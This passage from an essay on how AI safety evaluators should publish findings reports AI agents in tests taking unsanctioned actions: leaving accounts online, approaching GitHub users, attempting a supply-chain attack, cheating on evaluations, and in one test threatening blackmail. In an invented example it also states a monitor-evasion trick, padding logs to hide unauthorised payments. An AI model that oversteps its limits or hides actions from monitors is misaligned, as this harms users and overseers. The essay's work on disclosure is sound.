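| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 122 | 10 | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
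| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If AISI had published only the first row, readers would have greatly underestimated how common the problem was in Mythos 5 and overestimated it in the other models. The figures for named models also have limits. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The other five models had only about nine runs each on average. A model that misbehaved in one run in ten would still have about a 39% chance of a clean record over nine runs, so the results for these five offer little reassurance.

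AISI kept the results in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* anonymous even though it had already published named evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 that December. It explained that the report was meant to show general progress, not to compare companies. But in July 2026, AISI and CAISI (2026) criticised the safeguards of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by name, while the maker of the model whose safeguards failed in ten minutes is still unnamed. AISI relies on the leading Western developers for early access, which may partly explain the difference.

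Pooling results across companies loses the least information when every company has the same weakness. AISI could jailbreak every system it tested, so customers learned that changing supplier would not remove the problem. Pooling is also reasonable if companies would otherwise refuse to take part, or if the main readers must prepare for a danger whichever model it comes from.

An evaluator that has to pool its results can still limit what the public loses. It could publish the full range of results, for example that two of six systems were breached within an hour, and agree in advance to name any company that hasn't improved by the next edition. It could also let each company publish its own result, provided it publishes all of it. Companies with the strongest results would probably do so, and customers could ask the others why they hadn't. The evaluator should warn participants beforehand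 that if five of six companies identify themselves, everyone will know which company is the sixth.

### Writing about evidence readers can't see

An evaluator that can't publish its evidence should start with a conclusion specific enough for the company to dispute and a later test to contradict, such as "The monitor missed most of the unauthorised payments in our tests" rather than "We have concerns about the monitor". Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit reports follow a standard structure covering the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, which would make omissions easier to spot.

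The evaluator should then say how confident it is and why. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On a different set of similar questions, the model might reasonably score anywhere from 74% to 89%, so a competitor that scored 87% may be no better. AISI and CAISI labelled their Kimi K3 results preliminary and explained that the model's overall hacking score was less certain than others because it came from a single test of 41 tasks. The evaluator should also say when it is sure of a score but unsure what it means outside the test, as AISI was about Mythos Preview's attack on an undefended network.

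A description of the evaluator's access shows readers what it could have missed. SecureBio promises to list which versions of a model it could test and to say when its access was inadequate. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) leaves GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of one analysis because the institute couldn't read all of their reasoning. It also describes its counts of attempted cheating as minimums because the detection software may have missed some.

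Readers also need to know who removed material, what kind it was, and whether its removal affects the conclusion. METR told readers this about Anthropic's redactions, and SecureBio makes a similar statement whenever it redacts. Most redactions matter less than readers fear, and saying so keeps them from imagining something worse. If a redaction does matter, the evaluator should ask readers to have less confidence in the conclusion.

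The evaluator should report the company's disagreement in words the company accepts, and separate disputes about facts from disputes about their importance. A company that says "the tests were unrealistic" may accept every number in the report. Readers can often judge that kind of objection themselves if they know how the tests differed from ordinary use.

### Regular dates and sudden silences

If an evaluator publishes irregularly, people try to interpret the gaps. Customers may take silence as a good sign, while investors may suspect a dispute over a bad result. The Cato Institute (August 2026), a libertarian think tank, made this complaint about the American government's secret testing. It warned that people could attribute an approval to cronyism or to evaluators ignoring a serious flaw, and could ask the same questions about a decision to block a model.

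Organisations can reveal a secret by staying silent, and some have done so deliberately. The discussion site Reddit stated in one annual report that it had never received a particular type of secret government order for user data. It left that statement out of the next report, in 2016, and many readers concluded that it had received such an order. An evaluator could publish a similar statement each quarter that no company had blocked any of its findings. It should first get the agreement of the companies it evaluates, since a court might treat a deliberate omission as a breach of confidence.

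If an evaluator publishes on a fixed timetable, the date of a report reveals nothing, and the timetable explains why the report is coming out now. According to AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the institute ran its first published tests in April 2024 and released the results the following month, ahead of an AI summit that Britain was co-hosting. The timing was probably sensible, because ministers were about to discuss the subject, but a sceptic could call it promotion. Out-Law reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents of summer 2026 were a publicity stunt for the developers' models.

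AISI has said it will publish the *Frontier AI Trends Report* regularly. Its list of publications up to late October 2026 doesn't include a second edition, though a yearly one would not have been due until December. AISI's reports on individual models follow no obvious timetable. If it publishes nothing about a new model, outsiders can't tell whether it didn't test the model, hasn't finished or isn't allowed to say. A public list of the models under test, with a date for each result, would remove most of that doubt.

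Serious findings shouldn't wait for the next edition. AISI's security team noticed the agents' unusual traffic on 28 July 2026, and the institute published its account a week later. Before publishing, it warned GitHub, the software-sharing site the agents had used, and worked with GitHub to delete what the agents had left there and notify the users they had approached.

Sometimes an outside event limits how long an oversight body can wait to publish. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to let anyone download the model by 27 July, after which nobody could recall it. AISI and CAISI published their preliminary results on 23 July. Waiting for fuller tests would have made the report more precise, but people defending networks would have lost their few days of notice.

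### A model warning

Suppose an evaluator finds that a monitor fails to stop a company's AI agents from making payments nobody approved. The company, Larkfield, and its Harrow agents are invented. A warning of about 100 words might read:

> Larkfield's monitor for payments by its Harrow agents is unreliable. In our October tests, it missed 31 of 40 unauthorised payments. We are highly confident in this result but know of no real losses. Businesses should have a person approve every Harrow payment until Larkfield repairs the monitor. Customers who don't let Harrow make payments don't need to do anything. We tested the live monitor but could not see customer records. Larkfield removed our test method from this notice, which does not affect our conclusion. We told Larkfield on 19 October, and the agreed deadline has passed. Larkfield says our tests were unrealistic. We will update this notice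 by 15 December.

A finance manager can act on this immediately. An attacker learns that the monitor is weak, but would still have to discover how to get past it. Because there were only 40 attempts, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 88%. That range belongs in the full report, because even a failure rate of about 62% would justify the same advice.

The next version says too much:

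> Larkfield's monitor reads only the last 300 lines of an agent's log. An agent can hide an unauthorised payment from it by filling the log with routine entries afterwards. Eastmere Bank uses Harrow for its payments. A Larkfield engineer told us that managers had known about the problem since August.

The first two sentences are instructions for an attack, and the third supplies a target. The last sentence may be important, but it could expose the engineer, and it rests on one conversation. The evaluator should use documents to establish whether managers knew and, if they did, put that in the full report after Larkfield has had a chance to answer. Despite the detail, customers still don't learn what to do.

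It is just as easy to say too little:

> In a recent assessment, we found potential weaknesses in a developer's controls. We have shared our observations and look forward to further constructive engagement.

Nobody can act on this. Larkfield's customers don't know it concerns them, and customers of other companies may worry for no reason. It also leaves out the most useful fact about Larkfield's response, that the company missed a deadline.

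### After publication

The evaluator should publish the company's full reply next to the finding or link to it from the same page. When AISI announced its incident, readers had to look elsewhere for the companies' views. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) carried a statement from Anthropic calling for a broader discussion of how to test capable agents safely. SecureBio addresses the opposite problem, in which a company presents SecureBio's findings out of context. Where disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's.

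A reply can also lead to better evidence. Anthropic said it planned to assess the transcripts from AISI's tests itself. On 1 October AISI described changes to its security, and on 23 October it examined why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. It had also arranged for METR to review the incident, though they had not settled the review's scope when AISI first announced it. Outside review was especially important here because AISI's test design had contributed to the incident.

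Every evaluator will eventually publish a mistake, and when it does, it should correct the original page, date the change and explain what was wrong. The joint page on Kimi K3 gives 12 August as the date of its latest update but doesn't explain what changed, so anyone who had relied on it would have to compare versions to find out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) handles this better, with a dated log at the top. Six days after publication, OpenAI used the log to explain that finding no failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. If an error might have changed what readers did, the evaluator should also contact the people most likely to have acted on it.

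A correct finding can soon become misleading. In December 2025 AISI reported that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By February it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and the next models substantially outpaced even that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. In April Mythos Preview couldn't complete one of AISI's two simulated attacks, but a newer version soon completed both. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Stating the version and test date would be a good start, as in "This result applies to the version we tested on 12 April."

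The evaluator should test any repair on the product that customers use, with the original method and some variations, and report the result as precisely as it reported the problem. If it repeated only one attack, it would be overstating the result to write "Larkfield has fixed the monitor." A bank can decide whether to trust the monitor if the evaluator writes "The monitor now stops all 40 of the payments in our original test, and 37 of 40 new ones."

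A fix to one model may not carry over to the next. In the most serious part of the July incident, a Mythos 5 agent attempted a supply-chain attack, meaning it tried to insert malicious code into software that other people use. AISI later tested for the same behaviour in simulations and reported on 28 September that OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than the company's earlier models.

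Press coverage is often the first sign that a disclosure has gone wrong. In 2025 Anthropic published a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 threatened blackmail. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that most coverage did not stress that the researchers had set out to provoke blackmail and had tried repeatedly. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, could dismiss the result as one researchers had steered the model into producing. An evaluator can reduce this risk by putting the most important condition in the headline, where a journalist in a hurry will see it.

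Other signs are harder to see from outside. If attempts to exploit the weakness rise after the notice appears, the notice probably revealed too much, and the evaluator should warn other companies whose models might share the flaw. The evaluator will know about the rise only if the company has agreed to share its counts of these attempts. If customers stop using a product the finding didn't concern, the advice was unclear and the evaluator should rewrite it that day. If nobody has asked the company any questions after a month, the notice was probably too vague or reached people who couldn't act on it.
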